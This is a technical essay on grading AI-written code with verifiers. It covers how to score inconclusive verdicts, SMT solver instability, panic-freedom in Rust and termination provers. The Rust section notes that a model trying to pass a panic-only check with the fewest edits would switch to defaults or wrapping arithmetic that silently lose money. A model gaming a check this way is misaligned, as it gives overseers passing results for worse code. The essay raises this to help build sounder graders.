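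SV-COMP's task list has directories named after device drivers, BusyBox and the test suites of existing verifiers, among other things, but no directory name identifies a collection of AI-written programs. FormAI and VulBench-CPP contain thousands of generated programs, but tools assigned their labels, so the labels can't show how often those tools are wrong.

The competition's method for judging witnesses of unknown quality could partly replace known verdicts. If at least two validators reach a decision and at least 75% of them agree, their answer becomes the expected one. A grader could run several verifiers and accept a verdict on the same terms. But agreement is weaker evidence if the tools share code. The three leaders for overflow, UParalizer, UAutomizer and UTaipan, all build on the Ultimate framework, so an error there could affect all of them.

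The scoring table is more useful for choosing the verifier. The grader could have people establish the correct verdicts for a sample of generated programs, some with planted faults, and score several verifiers on it. The sample need not be large to test the 94% threshold. If a tool were wrong in one of every 17 "true" verdicts, the chance that 50 randomly chosen "true" verdicts would all be correct is (16/17)⁵⁰, or just under 5%. Fifty correct "true" verdicts in a row would be fairly good evidence that the tool meets the threshold on that kind of code. Equally strong evidence for a 99% threshold would take 299 in a row.

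## How should timeouts and unknown verdicts be scored?

SV-COMP gives a verifier zero points when it doesn't answer, but a grader still has to decide what to do with the program. In VulBench-CPP, ESBMC left most programs undecided, even after Mahmud and colleagues had edited the source code to help ESBMC read it:

| Verdict | Programs |
|---|---|
| Success within the bound | 1,501 |
| Fault found | 2,058 |
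| Timeout after 60 seconds | 3,036 |
| Parse error | 2,315 |
| Tool error | 8 |

The last three rows are inconclusive verdicts. They make up 5,359 of the 8,918 programs, so the pass rate depends mostly on how the grader treats them:

```
count them as failures:   1,501 / 8,918             = 16.8%
leave them out:           1,501 / (1,501 + 2,058)   = 42.2%
count them as passes:     (1,501 + 5,359) / 8,918   = 76.9%
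```

The choice also changes the ranking:

| Source | Unknown is a failure | Unknown is left out | Unknown is a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23.5% | 39.9% | 64.6% |
| Gemma | 15.9% | 47.8% | 82.6% |
| LLaMA | 17.9% | 46.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen | 12.0% | 35.3% | 77.9% |

Human code comes first, third or last, depending on the convention.

### One header line

Contest programmers often begin with `#include <bits/stdc++.h>`, an internal GCC header that includes the whole C++ standard library. ESBMC 8.0 can't parse any program that includes this file, because it conflicts with ESBMC's own models of the standard headers. The line appears in 84.1% of the human programs, 58.8% of Qwen's, 19.0% of LLaMA's and none of Gemma's.

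In the original code, ESBMC failed to parse 89.9% of the human programs but only 22.7% of Gemma's. Gemma's failures must have other causes. One possible cause is that about 10% of its programs don't compile.

Mahmud and colleagues made three edits that don't change what a program does. They replaced the header with individual standard headers, removed calls that speed up input and output, and added braces to some loops. After these edits, the share of human-written programs that ESBMC could decide rose from 7.1% to 58.9%, while Gemma's results stayed the same.

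These edits reverse the ranking of human and Gemma code under two of the conventions. If unknown counts as a failure, human code rises from at most 7.1% to 23.5%, while Gemma stays at 15.9%. If unknown counts as a pass, human code falls from at least 92.9% to 64.6%, while Gemma stays at 82.6%.

A grader should therefore try an ordinary compiler first. If the compiler rejects the program, as it did for 673 of the 8,918, the program has failed. If only the verifier rejects it, the result is inconclusive. Editing the code so that the verifier can read it can also help more than extra computing time. The three edits raised the share of decided programs from 21.7% to 39.9%, whereas doubling the loop bound and the time limit on the unedited code lowered it.

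### What each convention rewards

Counting unknown verdicts as failures favours short programs without loops. With an array of exactly 1,000 elements, a bound of 5 and unwinding assertions on, the verdict for the correct `find` is inconclusive and would score as a failure, while the stub passes because it has no loop.

Kolyakov and colleagues found that verification time grows slightly faster than the number of lines a harness covers, but harnesses that cover similar amounts of code can differ in running time by a factor of up to 10,000. Of the 57 verification runs that didn't finish, 22 involved features such as unbounded loops, recursion or buffers of arbitrary size.

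Counting unknown as a pass rewards code that the tool can't read or can't finish analysing. The past-the-end `find` would pass with the settings above. So would the 438 VulBench-CPP programs in which a sanitizer found an error but ESBMC reached no verdict.

Leaving out unknown verdicts is fair only if the undecided programs resemble the decided ones. In VulBench-CPP they didn't, since sanitizers flagged 15.6% of the undecided programs that ran a test and 10.1% of the decided ones. This is partly because ESBMC decided fewer of the AI programs, which sanitizers flag more often. Leaving out unknowns can also help a model whose difficult programs time out, because the grade covers mainly its easy ones.

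Inconclusive verdicts needn't be this common. In the projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied, 97.2% of verification runs finished. Of those, 97% took no more than a minute, so their longer time limit isn't the main reason. A more likely reason is that engineers wrote those harnesses for single functions and could adjust them until verification finished, whereas ESBMC received whole contest programs with unrestricted inputs. A harness that states the task's input limits should therefore reduce timeouts as well as false alarms.

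### The same program with a different verdict

Two runs of the same ESBMC configuration disagreed on 537 programs, or 6% of the benchmark. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this to timeouts, which depend on machine load. When unknown verdicts count as failures, LLaMA and Gemma are only two percentage points apart, so a second run could reverse their order if most of the changed verdicts were for one model's programs.

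The solver can add variation even on an idle machine. SMT problems can take exponential time in the worst case, so solvers use heuristics to choose where to search first. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues explain in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) that these heuristics typically break ties by the order in which the formula lists its declarations and assertions. Changing that order doesn't change the formula's meaning, but it can make the search much longer.

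Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how often this happens. They collected 17,043 queries, the formulas that a verifier sends to a solver, from six verified software projects. They made 60 variants of each query by each of three methods: reordering its assertions, renaming its symbols and changing the solver's random seed. The solver had 60 seconds for each variant.

A query is stable if the solver proves at least 95% of its variants, unsolvable if it proves fewer than 5%, and unstable in between. Sixty variants are enough, because a query with a true success rate below 95% has less than a 5% chance of succeeding on all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ is about 4.6%). With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable overall, and the worst project had 5.0%.

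Even a 2.6% instability rate can matter, because one program may produce many queries. If a verifier sends one query per function and each has an independent 2.6% chance of being unstable, a program with ten functions has a 23% chance of having at least one unstable query.

When Zhou and colleagues extended the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds for two of the projects, the share of unstable queries stayed about the same. Upgrading the solver sometimes increased instability. Between two versions of Z3, 285 queries went from stable to unstable, and two small changes to how Z3 orders parts of a formula accounted for 192 of them. Z3's developers have since merged a fix. This is consistent with *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, in which Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suspect that much of today's instability comes from fixable engineering problems rather than a fundamental limit. In the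 meantime, a grader should use the same solver version for all models and record which one it was.

Unstable queries are less common with the Rust verifier Verus. *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, by Shah, Zhou and colleagues, reports that 1% of queries in Verus projects are unstable. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports no unstable queries among the 363 in one Verus project and a rate of 1.4% in a version of another.

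ESBMC's queries seem to be less stable. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, reordered the assertions in queries that ESBMC had produced and gave the solvers 20 minutes for each. Of 100 randomly chosen queries, 8% were unstable with Z3 and 6% with cvc5, another widely used solver. Of 100 queries that had timed out on at least one of the two solvers, 29% were unstable with Z3 and 9% with cvc5. These figures aren't directly comparable with Mariposa's, because Evans and colleagues also count a query as unstable if the solver always finishes but its running time varies greatly.

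In these experiments, an unstable query gets an answer on some runs and none on others, or is answered faster on some runs than on others, but its verdict doesn't switch between "safe" and "faulty". A grader that trusts the solver's answers can therefore try several times and accept the first definite verdict.

### Making the queries themselves more stable

*Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues) attributes 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to irrelevant facts. Its tool, Shake, removes such facts before the solver starts. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues) reports that Shake reduces instability on the Mariposa queries by 29% with Z3 and 41% with cvc5. The paper's own tool, also called Cazamariposas, looks for the particular facts that make a query unstable, and it repaired 70% of 615 unstable queries.

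Another approach is to rewrite every query into a standard form, so that reordered or renamed versions become identical. Amrollahi and colleagues show that doing this perfectly is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem with no known algorithm that is always fast. Their approximate method made running times less variable in their own tests. Zhou, Shah and colleagues report that, on the Mariposa queries, the method reduced instability by 20% in one project but increased it by 76% in another and by 4% overall.

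Shake and Cazamariposas rely on how deductive verifiers build their queries, with one goal and many background facts, so a grader that uses ESBMC would have to adapt both.

### What the other remedies cost

**Fixed resource counts.** Some solvers can stop after a set amount of internal work instead of a set number of seconds. The verdict then depends much less on how busy the machine is, which should remove many disagreements like the 537. This needs no extra runs, but the *Mariposa* study warns that the counts often omit some of the work and aren't comparable between solvers or versions. Renaming a variable can still change the verdict. The grader also needs a time limit for runs that take unexpectedly long.

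**Repeated runs.** If a solver succeeds on a share r of a query's variants, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability r = 50%, three independent attempts have an 87.5% chance of at least one success. If r is close to zero, repeating the run wastes time. Retrying VulBench-CPP's 3,036 timeouts three times each would take up to 152 hours of processor time, and 60 times each would take up to 126 days. Changing only the random seed is easy but misses many unstable queries. In one Mariposa project, 36.9% of the unstable queries were detected only by reordering, and 3.9% only by changing the seed.

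More time can't help when the solver quickly returns "unknown", so it is useful to record these results separately from timeouts. Shah and colleagues found that most failed variants either ended in a quick "unknown" or used up their whole time limit.

**Several solvers.** Evans and colleagues also tested hard queries from KLEE, a tool that explores the paths through a program. Z3 solved 99% of the reordered versions and cvc5 solved 12%, so a grader using only cvc5 would have missed most of the answers. Each additional solver can require another full run, and it may not accept the same input. In the *Mariposa* study, cvc5 couldn't parse the queries from two of the verification languages, and after conversion it solved only about 14% of those from one project. A second solver also doesn't help with parse errors, which occur before any solver starts.

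**Bounds on the pass rate.** Reporting the lowest and highest possible pass rates, 16.8% and 76.9% for VulBench-CPP, takes no extra computation and requires no assumption about the undecided programs. But wide ranges rarely settle a comparison. Here the ranges for human code and all three models overlap, so they don't establish a ranking.

Tihanyi and colleagues report that "at least 62.07%" of the programs in FormAI-v2 are faulty, which is a bound of this kind. Together with the share that ESBMC verified, it puts the pass rate between 8.3% and 37.9%. Their random sample, run with the same settings, had a pass rate of 41.6%, which is above that range. The range accounts for missing verdicts but not for definite verdicts that change between runs.

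**A separate "undecided" column** also takes no extra work, and it is more useful if it gives the causes. Kolyakov and colleagues list 25 timeouts, 29 runs that exhausted the memory, and one case each of a build error, a missing solver and an unsupported language feature. A missing solver is the grader's mistake and isn't evidence about the code, so the grader should install the solver and repeat the run. The drawback of the column is that three shares per model don't produce a single ranking.

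**Falling back to sanitizers.** A grader can run the undecided programs on test inputs with sanitizers switched on. For VulBench-CPP, this divides the 8,918 programs as follows:

| Evidence | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ESBMC reports a fault | 2,058 | 23.1% |
| ESBMC undecided, sanitizer reports an error | 438 | 4.9% |
| ESBMC reports success within the bound | 1,501 | 16.8% |
| ESBMC undecided, sanitizers report nothing | 2,362 | 26.5% |
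| ESBMC undecided, no sanitizer run | 2,559 | 28.7% |

Running the tests with sanitizers usually takes little time compared with a minute of model checking. Providing inputs takes more effort. Most of the programs in the last row belong to tasks without public tests, and the others don't compile. A fuzzer could supply inputs for the programs that do compile, but someone would have to specify which inputs each task allows. The 2,362 programs in the fourth row have passed only a few tests, so they shouldn't receive the same score as programs with a completed proof.

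## Should Rust code be free of panics?

When Kani reports a fault in safe Rust code, it is nearly always a panic. Rust programmers disagree about whether every panic is a fault, so even a definite verdict can be hard to score.

### Where panics come from

A Rust function that can fail usually returns a `Result`, which holds either a value or an error. A function that may have nothing to return returns an `Option`, which is either a value or `None`. Calling `unwrap()` on either one takes out the value, and panics if there isn't one. `expect()` does the same but includes a message from the programmer in the panic.

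Other panics come from checks that the compiler inserts. In HarnessLLM, Wang and colleagues detect possible panics by searching for both `unwrap` calls and these inserted checks. Each of the following lines can panic:

```rust
let a = v[i];              // i is past the end of v
let b = x / y;             // y is 0
let c = x + y;             // the sum doesn't fit (debug builds)
let d = maybe.unwrap();    // maybe is None
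let e = &s[0..1];          // the first character of s takes two bytes
```

Whether the third line panics depends on how the programmer compiles the program. Ferrous Systems' *Building Robust Programs with Kani* explains that integer overflow panics in debug mode and wraps around in release mode by default, but programmers can change this. When an unsigned 8-bit number wraps around, 255 + 1 becomes 0. Unlike signed overflow in C, wrapping in Rust isn't undefined behaviour, but the result is usually wrong. The other four lines panic in both modes.

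By default, a panic unwinds the thread, which means Rust goes back through the functions that were running, releases the memory and files they held, and ends the thread. Other threads continue, and a server can catch the panic and reply to that one request with an error. With the setting `panic = "abort"`, the whole process ends at once without clean-up. A program for a device with no operating system must supply its own panic handler, which often restarts the device or loops forever.

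A panic is memory-safe and often prevents a memory error. The check on `v[i]` stops the program before it can read outside the array, as it did with the off-by-one index in Bun.

In Firecracker, Kani found the panic that a guest system could trigger at boot, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in related code that might let a guest with administrator rights crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, run its own code on the host. A crash-freedom grade counts each as one fault, although the out-of-bounds write is far more dangerous.

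### When stopping is the failure

On 18 November 2025, a panic caused much of Cloudflare's network to return error pages for about three hours. The network carries traffic for many websites, and Cloudflare (2025) calls the outage its worst since 2019.

The trouble began when a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. The query's results went into a file of "features", traits that a machine-learning model uses to detect requests from bots. Cloudflare's new proxy, written in Rust, had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The bad file contained more than 200. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* suggests that the function `append_with_names` checked the limit. The code then called `unwrap` on the resulting error and panicked.

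Unwinding couldn't contain the damage, because every request that needed the bot module depended on the same file. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes. While only part of the database had the new permissions, some of these files were good and others bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Engineers ended the outage by manually restoring an earlier file.

The proxy could have done this itself by rejecting the new file and keeping the old one. The outage is a strong argument for panic-freedom because the program had detected the problem and produced an error value that it could have handled, but `unwrap` stopped the program instead.

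The argument is also strong when an attacker can choose the input. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) reports on AI agents that searched open-source Rust projects for security faults. The 63 findings confirmed by a working demonstration include panics on untrusted input, though the report doesn't give the number of panics. Some faults were in parsers two or three layers below the application, so developers could avoid `unwrap` in their own code and still ship a program that an attacker can crash.

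The Firecracker panic is a weaker example than it seems. Firecracker runs each virtual machine in its own process, so a guest that crashes that process mainly stops itself.

Delmas and colleagues report that a function in Cedar, an open-source language for writing access rules, could panic. The function, `contains_at_least_two`, checks whether a text contains a search string at least twice, and the panic could occur if the search string was a character of several bytes. In Rust's text encoding, "é" takes two bytes, so code that resumes its search one byte after the start of an "é" lands in the middle of the character, and splitting the text there makes Rust panic. Cedar's developers were already checking its answers against a formal reference model, but only Kani found the fault. Delmas and colleagues don't say whether any real access rule could trigger it. If one could, the service using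 Cedar would get no decision on whether to allow the access.

In an operating system kernel, a panic can stop every program on the machine. A device that controls a motor may have no safe way to stop halfway through a movement. Such code needs a planned response to every failure, so a grader has good reason to reject it if any input can make it panic.

### When stopping is the right response

Rust's usual convention is to return a `Result` for failures that a caller should expect, such as a missing file, and to panic when the program's own assumptions are false. If a banking program detects that its records contradict each other, any of them could be wrong. If the program continues, it could write the wrong ones to disk or send them to other systems, where they are much harder to fix than a stopped program.

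Cloudflare's outage also shows what can happen when a program keeps running on bad input. Some customers were still on the old proxy, which received the same bad file. It returned no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. According to Cloudflare, customers with rules to block bots would have seen many false positives, meaning their sites turned away real visitors.

That comparison doesn't show that stopping was better. During the outage, Cloudflare moved two of its services back to an earlier version of the proxy because the impact was smaller on that version, where customers who didn't use bot scores noticed nothing. A wrong score does little harm if most users ignore it, but a wrong payment or medicine dose can do a lot.

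However, a stop is easier to notice. An automated test detected the outage at 11:31, three minutes after it began. Finding the cause took about two more hours, partly because the team at first suspected an attack. The panic message Cloudflare published shows only that the code called `unwrap` on an error value. An `expect` message such as "feature file exceeds 200 entries" might have shortened the search.

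The KVM Forum slides *Firecracker Lessons from the Trenches* describe an older fault in which Firecracker added an offset and a length without checking for overflow. According to the slides, the result could be either a silent failure or a panic. The developers replaced the plain addition with checked arithmetic, which avoids both by reporting an overflow to the calling code.

Avoiding a panic can also lead to a memory error. Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues (2026), in *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*, compare two machine translations of `xrealloc`, a C function that resizes a block of memory. One panics when it can't get the memory. They prefer the other, which returns a null pointer, because the caller can then handle the failure. But the code comes from GNU programs, where `xrealloc` by convention ends the program when memory runs out, so its callers don't check for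 null. If a caller used the null pointer, the result would be a memory error instead of a controlled stop. Their general advice, to return a `Result`, is safer because the caller can't reach the value without dealing with the error in some way.

### A rewrite that passes and is worse

This function subtracts a withdrawal from an account balance. `amount` is `None` if the customer didn't enter a valid number.

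```rust
fn withdraw(balance: u32, amount: Option<u32>) -> u32 {
    let n = amount.unwrap();
    balance - n
}
```

Kani would report two faults, a possible `None` and a possible overflow when `n` is larger than `balance`. Two small edits remove both:

```rust
    let n = amount.unwrap_or_default();    // None becomes 0
    balance.wrapping_sub(n)                // wraps on purpose
```

The function can no longer panic. With a balance of 50 and a withdrawal of 80, it now returns 2³² − 30, so the customer has more than four billion. Using `saturating_sub`, which stops at zero, looks more sensible but lets the customer take 80 and pay 50. The best version returns errors:

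```rust
fn withdraw(balance: u32, amount: Option<u32>)
        -> Result<u32, &'static str> {
    let n = amount.ok_or("no amount")?;    // ? passes the error on
    balance.checked_sub(n).ok_or("not enough money")
}
```

| Version, with a balance of 50 | Withdraw 30 | Withdraw 80 | No amount | Panic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, debug build | 20 | panic | panic | fails |
| Original, release build | 20 | 4,294,967,266 | panic | fails |
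| Default and wrapping | 20 | 4,294,967,266 | 50 | passes |
| Default and saturating | 20 | 0 | 50 | passes |
| Returns errors | 20 | error | error | passes |

A grader that checks only for panics gives the last three versions the same grade, and ranks the two that lose money above the original. The version that returns errors also requires changing every caller, so a programmer or model trying to pass with the fewest edits will choose a default.

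Some tools already suggest this edit. When thai-lint's *unwrap abuse linter* finds an `unwrap`, its suggestions include passing the error on and replacing the `unwrap` with `unwrap_or()` or `unwrap_or_default()`. One of its examples is a program that panics if it can't open its configuration file. With a default, the program could start with an empty configuration without reporting the error.

A grader can't ban all defaults and wrapping, because both are sometimes correct. A missing discount code should mean a discount of zero, and many hash functions rely on wraparound. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a rubric for human reviewers, developed for a US defence programme. The rubric's lowest level for error handling covers `unwrap` in normal execution, discarded errors, and special values such as −1 that stand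 for failure, so replacing one of these with another doesn't raise the score. But people have to read the code, which is impractical for a million programs.

### Counting panics in AI-written Rust

The nearest available figures are counts of programs that failed when run, not of places in the code that could panic. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected faulty solutions to programming-contest problems from seven models, most of them small or older, such as GPT-4.1-mini. Among the solutions that compiled, 11,038 in Rust had a run-time error, compared with 9,135 in C, 8,279 in Java and 5,605 in C++.

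Rust has the highest count partly because it reports more mistakes. Vaughan (2026), in an article about the study, puts numeric overflow at 44.0% of the Rust errors and attributes this to panics in debug mode. If that share applies to all 11,038 Rust errors, other causes account for about 6,200, which is close to the figure for C++. A C++ program with the same overflow may keep running and print a wrong answer, which Nogueira and colleagues did not count. Ranking languages or models by crashes would therefore favor code that overflows without crashing.

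Searching the source for possible panics can give different results depending on the tool. Tadesse and colleagues checked seven command-line programs, each in three machine translations and one human version. Clippy, Rust's standard tool for finding common mistakes, gave no warnings about panics for any version, whereas GPT-4o gave some for all four. Clippy's rules against `unwrap` and unchecked indexing are off by default, which may explain the difference.

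A simple count would also include calls that can't panic. One of the human-written programs tests `current_pos.is_ok()` and calls `current_pos.unwrap()` only if the test succeeds. A search for `unwrap` flags this line even though a model checker can prove that the call never panics.

### Deciding which panics to allow

A grader can specify which inputs may cause a panic, rather than forbidding or allowing all panics. Runtime Verification, a company that does formal proofs, takes this approach with a parser. The properties it checks require that no input causes undefined behaviour and that well-formed input never causes a panic. The parser is meant to panic on malformed input.

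For `withdraw`, the rule could be that the caller must supply an amount no larger than the balance:

```rust
fn withdraw(balance: u32, amount: Option<u32>) -> u32 {
    let n = amount.expect("caller must supply an amount");
    assert!(n <= balance, "caller must check the balance");
    balance - n
}
```

The `assert!` matters because a release build would otherwise wrap instead of stopping. Checking the rule takes two kinds of harness. The first assumes that the caller has followed the rule, and Kani should then prove that no panic can occur. The second assumes that the caller has broken the rule and is marked `should_panic`, so Kani succeeds only if it finds a panic. The wrapping version passes the first kind and fails the second, so using both catches the silent rewrite that a panic check alone rewards.

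A `should_panic` harness passes if even one input causes a panic. A function that panics on a missing amount but wraps around on an overdraft would therefore pass a harness that allows both mistakes. The grader should write a separate harness for each mistake and put a cover statement after the call to show whether any forbidden input still produces a normal result. If the task asks for returned errors instead of panics, the harnesses for forbidden inputs should test for an error.

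The first proof covers only callers that follow the rule, so the function's documentation has to state that rule. Okhravi and colleagues expect Rust documentation to include a "Panics" section whenever some input can cause a panic. A grader could use that section to find what the code's author assumed.

Such assumptions aren't safe for input from outside the program, because whoever supplies it may not follow the documentation. It isn't always obvious what counts as outside. Cloudflare's feature file came from the company's own database, so a harness that limited it to 200 features would have seemed reasonable, but with that limit Kani would have missed the panic. Cloudflare now plans to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as input from users.

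## Can termination be checked automatically?

A proof that a function never panics doesn't show that it ever returns. Termination needs its own check, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no check can be right about every program. Suppose a procedure `halts` could always tell whether a program stops. Someone could then write this program:

```
program q:
    if halts(q): loop for ever
    else:        stop
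```

If `halts(q)` answers yes, q loops for ever, and if it answers no, q stops. Both answers are wrong, so `halts` can't exist.

No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it terminates, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. A tool can still answer correctly for many programs and return "unknown" for the rest.

Termination is even harder to check than crash-freedom. A tool that runs a program on every input for longer and longer will eventually find any crash. Vanegue, Villard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-Termination Proving* that no such search exists for termination. No procedure can eventually recognise every program that always stops, or every program that may run for ever.

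The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but the loop in `find` has a finite number of states. For a given array and `x`, only two 32-bit variables carry over from one iteration to the next, so there are at most 2⁶⁴ states. A tool could in principle check them all, but there are far too many to do so in practice.

### Ranking functions

A ranking function is the decreasing quantity in a termination proof, a whole number that falls in every round and never goes below zero. For the correct `find`, hi − lo + 1 works, which is the number of candidates left. It starts at n, and it is at least 1 whenever the loop condition `lo <= hi` holds. Since `mid` lies between `lo` and `hi`, a round that doesn't return has one of these effects:

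```
after lo = mid + 1:   hi - (mid + 1) + 1  =  hi - mid   <=  hi - lo
after hi = mid - 1:   (mid - 1) - lo + 1  =  mid - lo   <=  hi - lo
```

Either way, the new value is at least one less than the old one and is not negative, so the search takes at most n rounds.

A tool can look for a ranking function by starting with a formula with unknown coefficients, such as p·lo + q·hi + r, and using a solver to find values that meet both conditions. Here p = −1, q = 1 and r = 1 meet them.

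Some loops need more than one formula to prove that they terminate. In `while (x > 0) { x = x + y; y = y - 1; }`, `x` grows while `y` is positive. If overflow is ignored, `y` eventually becomes negative, and then `x` falls until the loop stops. A multiphase ranking function describes such a sequence of phases. *AProVE (KoAT + LoAT)* (Lommen and Giesl, 2025) describes a prover that searches for these functions automatically.

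### Recurring states

A loop may still terminate if a tool finds no ranking function for it, because the tool may have missed one. Proving that it doesn't terminate takes different evidence, most simply a state that the program can reach and then return to.

The version of `find` that sets `lo = mid` loops forever when `a = [1, 3]` and `x = 3`, even though 3 is in the array. The search starts with `lo = 0` and `hi = 1`, so `mid` is 0. Since `a[0]` is less than 3, the program sets `lo` to 0, which it already was, and the same step repeats.

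A loop can run forever without repeating an exact state. One of Vanegue and colleagues' examples sets `x = 1` and `y = 0` and runs `while (x) y++`. The value of `y` is different in every round, at least until it overflows. The loop condition depends only on `x`, so to prove that the loop never ends, it is enough to show that `x = 1` still holds after each round, whatever `y` is.

### Turning termination into an assertion

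A model checker that can only look for failing assertions can also look for a recurring state if someone adds the right assertion. Beyer, Jankola and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Program-Transformation Framework for Reducing Specifications to Reachability*, built a tool that rewrites programs in this way. For `find`, the method gives roughly this:

```c
int saved = 0, old_lo, old_hi;
while (lo <= hi) {
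    if (saved)
        assert(lo != old_lo || hi != old_hi);
    else if (nondet_bool()) {
        old_lo = lo;  old_hi = hi;  saved = 1;
    }
    ...
}
```

The solver can save the state in any round, so the assertion covers every pair of rounds. If it saves the state in round 1 of the looping version, the assertion fails in round 2. In the correct version, the assertion never fails.

If every variable has a limited range, proving that a program never repeats a state also proves that it terminates. This doesn't hold for programs that use structures such as linked lists, because a program that keeps adding elements can run forever without repeating a state.

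Beyer and colleagues tested the method on 386 SV-COMP tasks. The verifier Ultimate Automizer (UAutomizer in the competition results) solved 327 of them when they were rewritten as assertion problems, and 305 of the originals with its own termination analysis. The rewriting tool couldn't yet handle arrays or structures, so the test left out programs that use them, and the tool would have rejected `find` too.

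PROTON, which won SV-COMP's termination category in 2026, uses the same kind of assertion. It gives the rewritten program to CBMC and raises the loop bound step by step, up to 1,000 (Metta, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2024, *PROTON*). A failing assertion proves non-termination. The method misses any state that first recurs beyond that bound, and one SV-COMP program repeats a state only after 2³² iterations. The 2024 version also ignored loops that modify arrays and didn't handle recursion.

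If PROTON finds no recurring state within two minutes, it tries to show that the program terminates, using a method from an earlier tool. *VeriFuzz 1.4* describes the first steps, which are to unroll every loop a few times, check whether the unwinding assertions pass, and raise the bound if they don't. Passing unwinding assertions prove termination, but the method can also answer "terminates" without a proof. Metta and colleagues call it "high confidence, but unsound", and Beyer and colleagues left PROTON out of their comparison for this reason.

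### What defeats the provers

Ultimate Automizer and AProVE, which came second and third in 2026, try to prove termination. Ultimate Automizer treats a program as an automaton whose paths are sequences of statements. It picks a path that leads into a loop and around it, looks for a ranking function for that path, and removes every path that function covers. If no path remains, the program terminates. In `find`, a ranking function for the path through `lo = mid + 1` also covers the path through `hi = mid - 1`.

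AProVE compiles the C program to a simpler intermediate language and runs it with symbols in place of values. This produces a graph of all possible executions, which AProVE can reduce to a system of integer variables. One companion tool, KoAT, then tries to prove termination, and another, LoAT, tries to prove non-termination.

Arithmetic can defeat a prover even in a one-line loop. Lommen and Giesl give this example, in which both variables change at once:

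```
while (x1 < x2 and x1 > 0):
    x1, x2 = 3*x1, 2*x2
```

The loop always ends, because `x1` grows faster than `x2` and overtakes it. Starting from 1 and 100, this takes 12 rounds. Lommen and Giesl report that neither Ultimate Automizer nor 2LS, another strong prover, can prove that the loop ends. KoAT computes the values after k rounds, x1·3ᵏ and x2·2ᵏ, and compares how fast they grow. The argument assumes that the numbers never overflow.

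Without the condition `x1 > 0`, the loop runs forever from x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Ultimate Automizer and 2LS prove this, but PROTON reported that the loop terminates. In the 2026 competition, PROTON gave no wrong "terminates" verdicts, so its guesses work well on those tasks. A grader checking new code cannot tell which verdicts are guesses.

Programs that build data structures on the heap cause trouble for some provers, as do those that rely on large libraries. SV-COMP's 2026 results give separate scores for these groups of tasks:

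| Tasks | Maximum | PROTON | Ultimate Automizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap programs (201) | 390 | 352 | 168 | 286 |
| Linux device drivers (215) | 257 | 37 | 201 | not run |
| Programs using uthash (32) | 64 | 54 | 0 | not run |

The driver and uthash tasks are the closest of these to ordinary software, and each of the two leading tools does well on a different set. All 32 uthash programs terminate, so a tool that always answered "terminates" would get the full 64 points. Most of the driver tasks don't terminate, and for those a tool has to find an endless execution. PROTON's heap score is more impressive, because always answering "terminates" would have scored −6.

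Provers also have their own annual contest, the Termination and Complexity Competition, which draws on a public collection, the Termination Problems Data Base. KoAT's comparison of growth rates works only if the variables don't depend on one another in a circle. Lommen and Giesl cite a count in which only 26 of 1,511 loops from the collection broke this rule. The restriction therefore seems mild, although loops collected for testing provers may differ from those in ordinary code.

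### Fifty million lines of real code

Vanegue and colleagues say that the developers of AProVE and another recent prover, DynamiTe, told them nobody had used these tools on a real-world program. Both tools need a complete program with a `main` function, so they can't analyze a library by itself. This limitation matters less for a grader, which can write a small `main` to call each function.

Vanegue and colleagues built Pulse∞ for large codebases. It analyses each function separately and reuses the result wherever that function is called. It follows a loop for a few iterations, three by default, and reports an endless loop if the conditions that led to a point, including the loop condition, are unchanged when it reaches that point again. Pulse∞ never proves that a program terminates, even when it reports no endless loops.

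The researchers ran it on 23 open-source projects with 50.1 million lines in total. The Linux kernel, with 26 million lines, took under 11 minutes.

| Result for loops | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended endless loops | 38 | 14% |
| Loops meant to run for ever | 36 | 13% |
| Other alerts | 206 | 74% |
| All alerts | 280 | |

The paper's introduction reports 203 false positives, slightly fewer than the 206 in the third row. In theory the method produces none, but only if the tool has information about how library functions behave, which it often lacks. Vanegue and colleagues call the number very small for so much code, which is fair if a team reviews the alerts manually. A grader that failed every program with an alert would be wrong about three times in four on code like this.

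One of the 38 is in MP4Box, a multimedia toolkit. A loop over the points of a drawing moves to the next point only inside a `switch` on the point's tag, which has four cases. If a point has any other tag, the loop examines that point forever.

A separate check for functions that call themselves endlessly did better at Meta, where it ran on new code in Hack, the company's version of PHP. In a few weeks it stopped tens of these functions, with almost no false positives.

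### Time limits on tests

Most graders run the tests and fail any program that takes longer than, say, ten seconds, rather than use a termination prover. This works on complete programs of any size, and it would probably catch the looping `find`. That version hangs on four of the seven searches for the values 0 to 6 in the array [1, 3, 5]. The searches for 0, 1 and 3 finish normally, so a small test suite could miss the fault.

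Faults that depend on unusual input are harder to catch. A square-root routine in the cryptographic library OpenSSL looped for ever on invalid parameters, and an attacker could use it to hang a connection (CVE-2022-0778). Tests with valid parameters would have passed. In the network analyser Wireshark, a loop subtracted the number of bytes a parsing function had just handled from the number remaining. If the function handled none, the loop made no progress (CVE-2022-3190). A prover looking for a ranking function would have had to show that the number of remaining bytes falls in every iteration, which is false when the function returns zero.

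A timeout doesn't prove that a program runs forever. A loop that counts down from 2⁶³ terminates, but at a billion iterations per second it takes about 292 years. A grader should therefore record a timeout as "too slow" rather than "does not terminate".

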